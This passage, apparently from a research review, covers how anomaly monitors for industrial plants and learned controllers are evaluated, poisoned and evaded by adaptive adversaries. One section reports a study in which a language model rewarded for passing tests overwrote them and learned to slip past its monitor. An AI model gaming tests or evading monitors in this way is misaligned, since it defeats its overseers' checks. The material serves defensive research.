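That attack distorts unadjusted scores too. A monitor that flagged all ten hours of it, missed every other attack and raised no false alarms would still have an F1 of about 0.8. F1 on SWaT therefore does not measure how many attacks a monitor caught. For this reason, Shin and colleagues scored their HAI contest with a measure that also counts attacks. Of the 311 teams that submitted results, the top seven all built on the organisers' simple example model, which came 156th. Shin and colleagues concluded that preparing the data and processing the prediction errors had mattered more than the choice of model.

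### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

Some researchers try every possible threshold on the test data and report the best F1, as *Position* does. This measures how well the scores could separate attacks from normal operation, but an engineer has to choose a threshold before an attack. *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses a sounder procedure on SWaT, setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of validation scores and not using point adjustment.

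A threshold set on normal data can still produce far more false alarms than intended. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, scored the prediction errors and similar outputs of five detectors in the same way. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On SWaT's attack days, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of the normal time. One of the four, GDN, caught 93% of the attacked time, but its F1 would have been about 0.24, barely better than flagging everything. The fifth detector, GeCo, derives simple models of the process from normal records. It flagged 1.3% of the normal time and caught 69% of the attacked time.

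Normal readings had evidently changed between the first week and the attack days. Shi and colleagues did not identify the cause. The labels count the after-effects of earlier attacks as normal, so these may have contributed to the change.

One remedy is to keep updating the description of normal behaviour. Shi and colleagues did this with a 12-hour window, pausing the updates when there were too many alarms. This raised GDN's AUROC on WADI from 0.45 to 0.79 but lowered GeCo's on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52. The ten-hour attack was long enough to fill most of the window, so a monitor could learn it as normal. The weakness that Helm and colleagues found in their simulated agents also appears in records from a physical plant.

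Updating only where the old description fitted badly gave the best average AUROC over all 15 combinations of detector and dataset (0.81), compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. But Shi and colleagues judged the fit from the complete recording, which operators would not have when deciding whether to update.

### Rankings that depend on the measure

Shi and colleagues also found that the best detector on HAI depended on the measure. TranAD had the highest AUROC, 0.91 against 0.90 for another neural network, FuSAGNet. FuSAGNet had the highest average precision, 0.65 against 0.59 for TranAD. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls, so this gap matters more to an operator who has to answer the alarms.

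An overall score can also hide large differences between attacks. GDN's overall AUROC on HAI was 0.89, but its AUROC for individual attacks ranged from 0.25 to 0.999.

Results for the same detector can differ even more between papers. TranAD had an F1 of 0.825 on SWaT in Kreso and colleagues' comparison, but when Shi and colleagues scored its errors, they got an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. USAD's F1 on WADI is 0.542 in Kreso and colleagues' table and 0.232 in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. The digital twin's lead of 0.007 over TranAD on SWaT means little compared with differences this large.

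Newer measures fix part of the problem. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the proposed replacements for point adjustment on six other collections of data. A single set of random scores rarely did well on any of them. When Lyu generated many random sets and kept the best, AUROC-type measures became unreliable after about ten tries, while measures based on precision and recall mostly stayed reliable. Researchers who try dozens of settings and publish the best AUROC run the same risk.

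### Attacks hidden in the training data

All these experiments assume that the normal records really are normal. In a plant, a missing label or a badly merged file could put attack readings among them, and so could an intruder with access to the data archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on SWaT with contaminated training data. They contaminated it in three ways:

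- They added randomly chosen attack readings, as if they were normal.
- They added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- They left the attacks out and added random noise to some of the normal readings.

Ozbek and colleagues added or altered a number of readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They ran every combination three times, which made 396 contaminated runs. The worst case in the table is the lowest average F1 over the 12 combinations.

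| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse the stored readings are nearby | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby stored readings | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest stored reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
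| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal readings | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Departure from the main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from groups of similar readings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the reading | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.73 | 0.60 |

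With attack readings in the training set, three of the five best detectors on clean data ended up no better than flagging everything. These three compare a new reading with the stored readings closest to it, so a few stored attack readings can make a similar attack look normal. Adding random attack readings equal to 1% of the training set cut the F1 of all three by more than half. PCA, the one-class SVM, the histogram method and the isolation forest summarise the whole training set, and a few bad readings hardly change the summary. The added noise had little effect on any detector, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one strength.

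The design probably exaggerates the damage to the nearest-neighbour methods. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues randomly assigned each second of the record to training or test data. The 1% level added about 2,800 attack readings, roughly one for every 20 seconds of attack, so the contaminated training data contained near-copies of the test attacks. Future attacks might look quite different from those in the training data. But the design was also lenient, because Ozbek and colleagues reset each threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which few plants would have. This resetting also helps explain why PCA had an F1 of 0.81 here and 0.65 in Kreso and colleagues' tests on the same plant.

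If operators can't confirm that a plant's records are clean, they would do better with PCA or a one-class SVM than with the detector that scores highest on clean data. The same applies to a monitor fitted to a learned controller's own records if those records already include harmful behaviour.

### What programmed controllers leave untested

The controllers in these recordings did what their engineers had programmed them to do. SWaT's controllers followed written logic, and HAI used eight PID loops. In a typical SWaT attack, a controller received a false tank level and responded correctly to it. The recordings therefore contain no controller that pursued a badly specified objective, met conditions outside its training or carried a backdoor. Some of HAI's attacks resemble these failures more closely, because the attackers forged the command itself, for example by repeatedly opening a flow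 valve for a few seconds. In the data a monitor receives, this could look like a controller that had started to misbehave.

Programmed controllers may also make monitoring easier. A pump that starts and stops at fixed levels repeats the same cycle for days, while a learned controller that responds to prices and weather may never repeat itself exactly. Some monitors rely on the controller's written rules. In *PIA*, a language model writes checks based on pump characteristics, the balance of water in each tank and the controller's logic, and tests them against normal data. Without those tests, F1 fell by as much as 0.28. The checks on pumps and tanks would still apply if a neural network ran the plant, but there would be no written logic on which to base the others.

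### Learned controllers on real equipment

Few experiments run a learned controller on physical equipment. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) also say in *From Data to Valves* that learned heating and cooling controllers are rarely used outside simulation. Their system, which sets chilled-water valves in buildings, applies five checks to new readings before its forecasting model learns from them, to limit the influence of any corrupt reading.

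Researchers using real equipment have mostly measured how well the controller performs. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compared a controller trained on a real hydraulic rig with one trained only in simulation. The rig-trained controller followed the target force better in every test except the slowest, where the two were about equal.

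*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a home heating trial in which network faults sometimes stopped a command from reaching the thermostat. If the system logged the command as carried out, the controller learned from an action that had not happened. A monitor fitted to the same log would learn a false relation between commands and temperatures. The remedy was to read the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

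Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested a monitor for a learned controller on a real drone with four rotors. Model-based reinforcement learning produces both a policy and a model that predicts what the drone will do next. They kept the model running in flight and compared its predictions with the drone's actual movement. A large error could trigger an emergency stop. The monitor detected unexpected forces on the drone and, in simulation, changes in gravity and in the shape of a robot.

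The method would work with any learned controller that comes with such a model. But an unexpected force changes a drone's movement almost at once, while a controller that slowly drains a tank may cause only a tiny error at each step. Many water and chemical plants also cannot simply stop, so the monitor would need a fallback controller to switch to.

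## Tests against an adversary who knows about the monitor

The attacks in the testbed recordings predate most of the monitors that researchers now test on them. Someone attacking a working plant can learn about its monitor first and avoid whatever it detects. Such an adversary is called adaptive. In several published tests, detectors that caught most of a fixed set of attacks missed most of the same attacks once the adversary adapted them to avoid detection.

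### Why detection rates on fixed attacks can mislead

A detection rate is an average over attacks that the researchers chose. The tank's CUSUM monitor has an allowance of 2 cubic metres per five-minute step and an alarm level of 30. Suppose engineers test it on 15 steady drains, from 0.5 to 7.5 cubic metres per step in increments of 0.5. It misses the four smallest and catches the other 11 before six o'clock, so its detection rate is 73%. Without the four smallest drains, the rate would have been 100%. An adversary who knew the allowance would choose a drain of 2 cubic metres per step, and the rate would be zero.

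The monitor would still limit the damage. For the running total to stay at or below 30 over n steps, the water lost must satisfy

total loss ≤ 2n + 30

Between midnight and six, a period of 72 steps, an adversary can cause a loss of at most 174 cubic metres without raising an alarm, which is less than half of the reserve. This limit holds however much the adversary knows, as long as the level gauge is correct. Over 24 hours of steady demand, the limit would grow to 606 cubic metres, more than the whole reserve, so the engineers would also need a slower check, such as one on each night's total loss. The harm an adversary can do before an alarm is therefore more informative than a detection rate.

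Random manipulations are also a poor substitute for an adversary. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. One model estimated the condition of the rig's parts from the sensor readings, and a detector checked whether the readings were consistent with each other. The adversary wanted a worn part to look healthy. The detector raised an alarm on 95.9% of random manipulations but on only 49.2% of those adapted to the detector and the adversary's goal.

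### The parts of a threat model

A test against an adversary means little unless the test's designers state what the adversary wants, knows and can do. The table lists what a plant's threat model should cover.

| Part | What to specify | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The harm the adversary wants to cause | Use up the reserve before six o'clock |
| Knowledge of the process | How well the adversary understands the plant | Knows the night-time demand and the size of the reserve |
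| Knowledge of the monitor | Its method, inputs and threshold | Knows that it uses CUSUM, but not the allowance |
| Access | The sensors, commands, training data and models that the adversary can read or change | Can command the valve but cannot alter the level gauge |
| Physical constraints | What the equipment and the action checks allow | The valve must stay between 5% and 95% open |
| Time | How long the adversary can prepare and act | Six months to prepare and one night to act |
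| Attempts | How many tries the adversary gets | One, because an alarm would start an investigation |

Goals can vary widely even at one plant. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, list several for the SWaT treatment plant, including overflowing a tank, bursting a pipe and wasting water. The same monitor can protect well against one goal and badly against another. Chebolu and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

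visibility = smallest change in the detector's evidence ÷ effect on the adversary's target

Low visibility means the adversary can have a large effect while barely changing what the detector measures. When the adversary controlled one temperature channel and one vibration channel, visibility was about 450 times as high for the rig's cooler as for its accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure. The detector and the compromised channels were the same in both cases.

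Engineers can use this ratio to decide which combinations of sensors to test first. In ten tests chosen this way, Chebolu and colleagues found a median of four manipulations that worked without triggering an alarm. They found none when they tested in random order. They also found four with a simpler ranking, based only on how strongly the sensors affected the target, so the ratio's main advantage is that it shows where the detector is weak.

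An adversary can mount an effective attack with only partial knowledge of the models. When Chebolu and colleagues gave the adversary approximate copies instead of the real models, the median effect was between 37% and 100% of the effect with full knowledge. Keeping the monitor's settings secret may therefore give an operator less protection than expected.

An adversary's access can include the training data. In their contamination tests on SWaT, Ozbek and colleagues assumed an adversary who never interacted with the finished detector, and they used the same contaminated records against every detector. An adversary who tailored the records to one detector might do more damage.

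Physical constraints need careful definition, because a disturbance can be unusual without breaking any limit. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, defined four levels of severity for tests on a simulated chemical process and a sodium cooling facility:

- An adversary who knows only the usual range of each reading stays where the plant normally operates.
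- One who also understands the physics moves readings to less usual values within the permitted range.
- A bolder one with the same knowledge pushes them to the limits.
- The last level, a control condition, has no such restraint.

An ordinary limit alarm has nothing to respond to at the first two levels, so a monitor has to improve on the alarm there. Blakely acknowledges that none of these adversaries probes the detector or optimises against it, so even the first two levels do not represent an adaptive adversary.

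The number of attempts matters because an adversary can try many plants. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* describes attempts on at least 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. If monitors at 30 plants each had an independent 90% chance of detecting an attempt, the chance of missing at least one would be 96%. If all 30 plants used the same monitor, detection would not be independent, and an attack that evaded the monitor at one plant could evade it at all of them.

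### What documented attacks suggest a test should include

Four attacks on real plants help show what "realistic" means. None of the affected sites is known to have used a learned controller, so these cases are evidence about adversaries, not about how such controllers fail.

Stuxnet was malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, it was used as early as 2009 and discovered in 2010. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that it interfered with the centrifuges' speed and falsified the reported sensor readings to avoid detection. A test should therefore include falsified readings, which are still a threat. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes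 a group, active since at least March 2026, that has altered the values on operators' screens in attacks on US infrastructure.

In December 2016, an attack on a substation near Kyiv cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. It followed a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid that had affected 250,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The malware used in 2016, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, could command circuit breakers using the grid's own communication protocols. Opening a breaker is an ordinary operation that does harm only at the wrong time or place. A test should therefore copy the attack's use of process knowledge by including valid commands chosen by someone who understands the plant.

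In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used the Triton malware to tamper with the safety controllers that run interlocks. Some of these controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the malware's discovery. If the tampering had gone unnoticed, the plant might have had no automatic protection in an emergency. A test should include cases in which the interlocks do not work, especially if the monitor's designers count on them to stop whatever the monitor misses.

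The best-documented recent case is the attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats nearly half a million homes and businesses. Suspicious activity at the heating plant had begun that March. At two sites, the attackers disabled protection relays, the devices that isolate electrical faults. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 people. There the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the heating stayed on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* reports that they locked the controllers so that staff could not restart them.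 The attack came during maintenance, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the operators first blamed a contractor's mistake.

The Polish attackers were patient, so a test should allow the adversary months to prepare and include attacks during maintenance, when operators expect odd readings and may dismiss an alarm. The locked controllers matter because the handover to a fallback controller will fail if the fallback runs on equipment that the adversary has disabled. In *Uzupełnienie raportu z incydentu w sektorze energii 29 grudnia 2025*, the Polish edition of the follow-up report, CERT Polska urges operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, because the second plant's shutdown first looked like an accident. Other attacks may have been recorded as faults.

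### Detectors before and after the adversary adapts

In one of the clearest comparisons, Erba and colleagues tested a neural network detector on WADI and on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors. The detector learns to reconstruct normal readings and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is too large. It wrongly flagged about 1% of normal operating time on each system. The table shows its recall. "One controller" means the adversary could alter only the readings that passed through one of the plant's controllers.

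| What the adversary has | Readings altered | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Old readings to replay | One controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Old readings to replay | All | 0 | 0.07 |
| Normal records from one controller | One controller | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Normal records from the whole plant | One controller | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Normal records from the whole plant | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
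| Full knowledge of the detector | One controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Full knowledge of the detector | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |

On BATADAL, an adversary with full knowledge of the detector did no better than one with only records of normal operation. The detector had learned how the plant normally behaves, and an adversary could learn much the same thing from similar records. On WADI, when the adversary controlled only part of the plant, full knowledge lowered the detector's recall to 0.12, compared with 0.36 when the adversary had only records. A test at one level of knowledge on one plant would have missed this difference between the plants.

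Limiting access helped mainly against the simplest adversary, who replayed old readings. Replaying them on every sensor hid the attacks almost completely, but replaying them on only some sensors could produce conflicts with the genuine readings from the others. In a further test on BATADAL, partial replay made detection more likely than no concealment unless the adversary controlled about 40 of the 43 sensors. Adversaries who took account of how the readings depend on each other avoided this problem.

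Erba and colleagues also ran a live trial on the WADI testbed, in which the adversary could alter every reading. The detector caught four of five manipulations when the adversary did nothing to hide them, and none when the adversary concealed them. It also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal running, so operators might have found it hard to tolerate even without concealed attacks.

A different type of detector, which learns rules relating a plant's sensors to each other, was no safer. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that its recall fell from 0.47 to 0.014 when the adversary controlled 4 of 43 sensors, and to as low as 0.0005 when the adversary controlled all of them. Adding random noise to the readings raised recall, so a test that used noise to represent an adversary would have made the detector look better than it was.

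The adversary can also be a learned policy. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, used reinforcement learning to find small, well-timed disturbances to a testbed in which industrial control equipment mixes liquids. The disturbances were meant to wear out valves and pumps and lower product quality without alerting five neural network detectors. The detectors' recall fell by 17–28% when the adversary knew nothing about how they worked, by 29–69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge.

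These disturbances suit processes such as blending and dosing, where stored liquid and normal variation hide small delays. Pasikhani and colleagues expect them to be harder to hide in fast motion control, where a delay of milliseconds may be obvious. They did not test detectors based on physical relations such as the balance of water in a tank, so the results do not show how well those would detect the disturbances.

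A common response is to train the detector on manipulated examples. Mustafa and colleagues did this for SWaT and report 95% accuracy on attacks that they had not used directly in training. But they had made the training examples by altering the same recorded attacks, so the test did not show how the detector would handle an adversary who chose new attacks. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, because 88% of the test data was normal and a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 88%.

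All these tests measured how often a detector raised an alarm, but that rate does not show how much harm the adversary could do. In the experiment by Chebolu and colleagues, the adapted manipulations avoided an alarm about half the time, but only 12–17% of them made a worn part look healthy. Manipulations aimed only at making the part look healthy succeeded more often, but nearly 98% of them raised an alarm. Trying to avoid the detector therefore made the adversary less successful, a benefit that an evaluation reporting only recall would not show.

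### Disturbing a learned controller

None of the detectors in those evaluations monitored a learned controller. In a master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn*, Broda-Milian (2024) attacked learned controllers in a simulator of buildings with batteries and solar panels. Every hour, the controller decides how much to charge or discharge a battery. The adversary slightly altered the readings the controller received to make it waste energy or put more strain on the grid.

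Broda-Milian tried to detect these changes with a statistical test of whether two sets of readings come from the same distribution. The test detected large disturbances more easily than small ones. Small disturbances that left some readings unchanged could pass for normal variation, but they also did less damage, so the adversary again had to give up some effect to stay hidden.

Controllers that had to pick a charge level from a fixed list resisted disturbances much better than those that could choose any amount, whichever learning algorithm had produced them. The most constrained disturbances had a negligible effect on the fixed-list controllers. One likely reason is that a small change in a reading can slightly shift a continuous command but may not be enough to move the controller to another item on the list. A plant's engineers could similarly restrict a controller to fixed levels before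 they install any monitor, which would leave the monitor with fewer harmful disturbances to detect.

Broda-Milian also trained a controller against a simulated adversary. Attacks affected this controller less, but its normal performance was worse. Under some attacks, it used more energy than an ordinary controller under the same attack. Engineers should therefore compare controllers' total performance under attack as well as the loss the attack causes.

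In another test, the adversary had only historical data about the controller. The adversary's disturbances changed the controller's decisions about twice as often as random noise of the same size. Random noise had to be roughly ten times as large to change them as often. An engineer who tested a controller only with small random sensor errors would therefore underestimate what an adversary with limited information could do.

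Automated searches for failures can also miss planted ones. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues tampered with a vehicle controller so that their trigger caused a crash every time. A standard test-generation tool produced one crash in 30 trials of the same controller.

A complete adaptive test would leave the monitor unchanged after the adversary has responded to it. Erba and colleagues did this, but PolicyGuard's developers did not.

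### When a controller is trained against its monitor

A controller can learn to evade a monitor without any outside adversary. This may happen if engineers penalise the controller during training for triggering the monitor's alarms. The controller can then score well either by behaving properly or by behaving badly in ways the monitor misses.

The best evidence comes from language models. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests that graded its answers. A monitor, which read either the answers or the model's activations, penalised answers that seemed to do this. With the basic version of either type of monitor, the model still ended up cheating in most training runs.

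Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with simulated ones that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random. The simulated monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. How well a monitor withstood training pressure therefore mattered more than its initial accuracy. The real monitors made the same mistakes repeatedly, which gave the model a pattern to learn that random mistakes do not provide. For example, the monitor that read answers was more likely to miss cheating when an explanation followed the code. Such explanations appeared in 5% of cheating answers in unmonitored training and 29% in training against that monitor.

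Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating, but they also made evasion more likely. Wong and colleagues got better results with a monitor fitted to examples from the same type of problem. It prevented all cheating when they repeated the training runs that had supplied the examples. In new runs, the model's activations still shifted in ways that made the monitor less sensitive.

Something similar could happen in a plant even if the controller had no concept of deception. Suppose training rewards the tank's controller for reducing pumping costs and penalises it for each alarm. Training would then favour a policy that drains slightly less than 2 cubic metres per step, because this saves money and never triggers the CUSUM monitor. The engineers would see fewer alarms after retraining and might conclude that the controller had become safer.

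Selection can have the same effect as a penalty. If engineers train 20 versions of a controller and install the one with the fewest alarms, they may pick the safest version or the one whose faults the monitor is worst at detecting. They could guard against this by keeping a second monitor, with different inputs, out of both training and selection. They would then need to investigate any controller that triggered no alarms on the first monitor but many on the second. They should also repeat the adversarial tests after each retraining, because the old results apply to a different policy.

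Wong and colleagues worked with text. There are far fewer ways to disguise an action when operating a valve than when writing an answer, so evasion may be harder for a plant controller to learn. But it can arise wherever a monitor has consistent gaps and training rewards exploiting them, and both conditions could occur in a plant.

### How much should the adversary know?

Few intruders understand both a plant and its monitor, and physics limits what even those few can do, so plant engineers can reasonably object that an all-knowing adversary is unrealistic. Recent attacks provide good evidence for this. Help Net Security's account of attacks in the second quarter of 2026 describes malware aimed at Israeli water plants that deleted itself because of a programming error, and whose harmful functions were unfinished anyway. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described many recent attempts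 as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". But an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer.

Physical limits also restrict what an adversary can do. A tank takes hours to drain, and in CityLearn the best-hidden disturbances did the least damage. A test that let the adversary change any reading by any amount would exaggerate the danger.

But an adversary does not have to know everything. On BATADAL, records of normal operation were as useful to an attacker as full knowledge of the detector, and Chebolu and colleagues found that attacks using approximate copies of the models could work nearly as well as attacks using the originals. Vendors, contractors and former employees may know a lot about a plant. The intruders at the large Polish heating plant had stolen sensitive information about its operations.

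Process knowledge is also becoming easier to get. Help Net Security describes an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker was looking for data to steal until an AI model identified a gateway to the industrial equipment and explained its importance. The attempt to get through the gateway failed, but a monitor may stay in service for many years, and a test that assumes an adversary without process knowledge could go out of date long before the monitor is replaced.

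Researchers can report results for several adversaries with different levels of knowledge and access, as Erba and colleagues and Pasikhani and colleagues did. The table below gives such results for the tank. In every row, the adversary can command the valve, but only within the limits set by the action check. The figures do not account for normal variation in demand.

| What the adversary knows | Level gauge | First alarm | Water lost before the alarm, or by six o'clock |
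|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know about the monitor, and closes the valve as fast as the check allows | Correct | 00:55 | 53 cubic metres |
| Knows that there is a monitor but not its settings, and closes the valve slowly | Correct | 01:35 | 63 cubic metres |
| Knows the monitor's allowance and alarm level | Correct | None | Up to 174 cubic metres |
| Knows the monitor's allowance and alarm level | Falsified | None | Up to 510 cubic metres |

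The last figure is the most that the valve's limits allow, so even the best-informed adversary in the table is bound by physics. A table for a real plant would need more columns to show the number of attempts, the time allowed and the share of attempts detected, along with the worst harm any attempt caused. The threshold must be the same in every row, and the table should state the false alarm rate at that threshold. Otherwise a monitor could appear to resist adversaries by raising alarms all the time.

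Operators can also use such a table to decide what to protect. In the tank, keeping the monitor's settings secret could stop the loss rising from 63 to 174 cubic metres. Keeping the level gauge trustworthy could prevent a rise from 174 to 510, which is more than the entire reserve. The operator would do better to spend money on a second, independent gauge than on hiding the settings.

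## From simulator to plant: what carries over and what does not

Engineers who want a table like that for a real plant will need a simulator, because they won't be allowed to drain a town's reserve as a test. When researchers have run the same tests in a simulator and on real equipment, failures in the simulator have usually recurred on the equipment. But the equipment has also failed many tests that were passed in the simulator, and monitors have usually needed some real data to work well.

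### Three gaps

A simulator can differ from a plant in its physics, in how it represents sensors and timing, and in the range of conditions it produces. Each difference changes a monitor's scores in its own way.

Suppose a monitor predicts the temperature of the chilled water in a cooling plant and scores the difference between the reading and the prediction. If the modelled physics is wrong, these errors no longer average zero. For example, a simulator might assume that the equipment is always clean. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how mineral scale, biofilm and dirt reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and how cleaning restores it at once. The monitor's average error would rise slowly and then drop on the day of the cleaning. This error can also depend on the load, so a correction that works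 in April may be wrong in August.

Even with perfect physics, a simulator may supply cleaner readings than the plant does. Real sensors add noise, which spreads the errors out. They also drift, and Luo and colleagues show temperature readings that jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. A delay adds an error that depends on how fast the temperature is changing:

size of error ≈ delay × rate of change

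If the water warms by 0.1 °C a minute and each reading arrives four minutes late, the reading is 0.4 °C too low. If the water cools at the same rate, the reading is 0.4 °C too high, and at a steady temperature it is correct. Over a day, a delay therefore widens the spread of the errors but barely changes their average. A monitor calibrated on quiet nights could raise false alarms every morning as the load changes.

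Modellers often replace a delay with a lag, which responds immediately but gradually. If a voltage swings back and forth once a second, a delay of a quarter of a second shifts the swing by a quarter of a cycle and leaves its size unchanged. A lag with a time constant of a quarter of a second shifts it by only about a sixth of a cycle and shrinks it to 54%. A controller that acts on the delayed signal can therefore push at the wrong moment and at full strength, which keeps the swing going, even though the same controller looks stable in a simulator that uses the lag. Thant, in *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area*, found that the usual lag was inadequate when engineers tried to reproduce a real oscillation on the US grid.

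The effect of unfamiliar operating conditions is the hardest to predict, because the monitor's model has to extrapolate. Its errors may be large, which causes false alarms, or small by luck, which can hide a fault. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so they fitted their models to plant records from an older, rule-based controller. Many of that controller's commands never varied. The models' predictions often did not depend on the commands at all, but were still accurate. A monitor that used such a model would look accurate until a learned controller began to vary the commands. Its errors would then grow even if the plant was healthy. A simulator run with only one controller could produce the same weakness.

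### What happens to an alarm threshold

In an invented example, the cooling plant's monitor checks the water temperature every five minutes, or 288 times a day. In simulation, its errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The engineers set the alarm at 1.5 °C in either direction, which is three standard deviations, so 0.27% of checks during normal operation raise a false alarm.

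On the plant, the errors have a mean of 0.4 °C and a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. If m is the mean, s the standard deviation and c the alarm threshold, the false alarm rate for bell-shaped errors is

P(Z > (c − m)/s) + P(Z < −(c + m)/s)

where Z is a standard normal variable. With c at 1.5, the rate is 8.5% + 0.9%, or about 9%. That is 27 false alarms a day, compared with fewer than one in simulation. The offset alone would have caused about 4 a day and the wider spread alone about 18.

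The engineers can restore the old rate by raising the threshold to about 2.6 °C, but the monitor then misses more faults. The table shows the chance that a single check detects a fault that shifts the reading by 2 °C. In the last column, the engineers subtract the 0.4 °C offset and then set the threshold at three times the plant's standard deviation.

| | Simulator | Plant, old threshold | Plant, higher threshold | Plant, offset removed |
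|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, either way | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.63 °C | 2.4 °C |
| False alarms per check | 0.27% | 9.3% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| False alarms a day | 0.8 | 27 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Detects a rise of 2 °C | 84% | 87% | 39% | 31% |
| Detects a fall of 2 °C | 84% | 55% | 10% | 31% |

Raising the threshold cuts detection of a 2 °C rise from 84% in the simulator to 39%. It cuts detection of a 2 °C fall even further, to 10%, because the offset pushes normal readings upwards and partly cancels the fall. Removing the offset makes the monitor equally sensitive to rises and falls, but a single check still misses more than two thirds of these faults.

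Averaging over time can recover much of the loss. If the errors are independent, the average of four checks has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and a threshold of 1.2 °C gives the same false alarm rate. Once the fault has lasted for four checks, the monitor would detect it 98% of the time. However, averaging four checks would not remove errors from wrong physics or drifting sensors, which can persist for hours.

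### Grid models and real disturbances

North American grid engineers have compared simulators with reality on a large scale, although they were testing models of power plants, not behavioural monitors. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software determines how the plant responds to a disturbance. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total (NERC, 2025). One cause it lists is that the models used to approve plants for connection did not reflect how the plants would behave.

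Some of the errors were in simple settings. NERC checked data on 150 plants, comparing the settings owners reported from the field with those in the model of the whole grid.

| Setting | What it controls | Field setting matches grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response | Whether the plant responds to changes in grid frequency | 87% |
| Up-droop gain | How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 46% |
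| Low-frequency deadband | How far frequency must fall before it responds | 35% |
| Down-droop gain | How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 30% |

A monitor built on the grid model would usually be right about whether a plant should respond, but often wrong about how much. Some of these mismatches may be owners' mistakes on NERC's worksheet, where they entered the down-droop gain in two places and the two entries agreed only 44% of the time.

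A model can be wrong even after engineers have checked it. ESIG's *September 23 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025), from an association of grid engineers, describes a real event in which equipment behaved differently from a detailed model that everyone had assumed was verified. To find out why, the engineers had to compare the inverter's settings, the model and the model's documentation, which used inconsistent names.

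A plant's settings can also change after its owner has corrected them. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) covers four disturbances in 2024, in each of which the grid lost between 532 and 1,046 megawatts. In one of them, plants shut down because a firmware update had restored settings that their owners had replaced.

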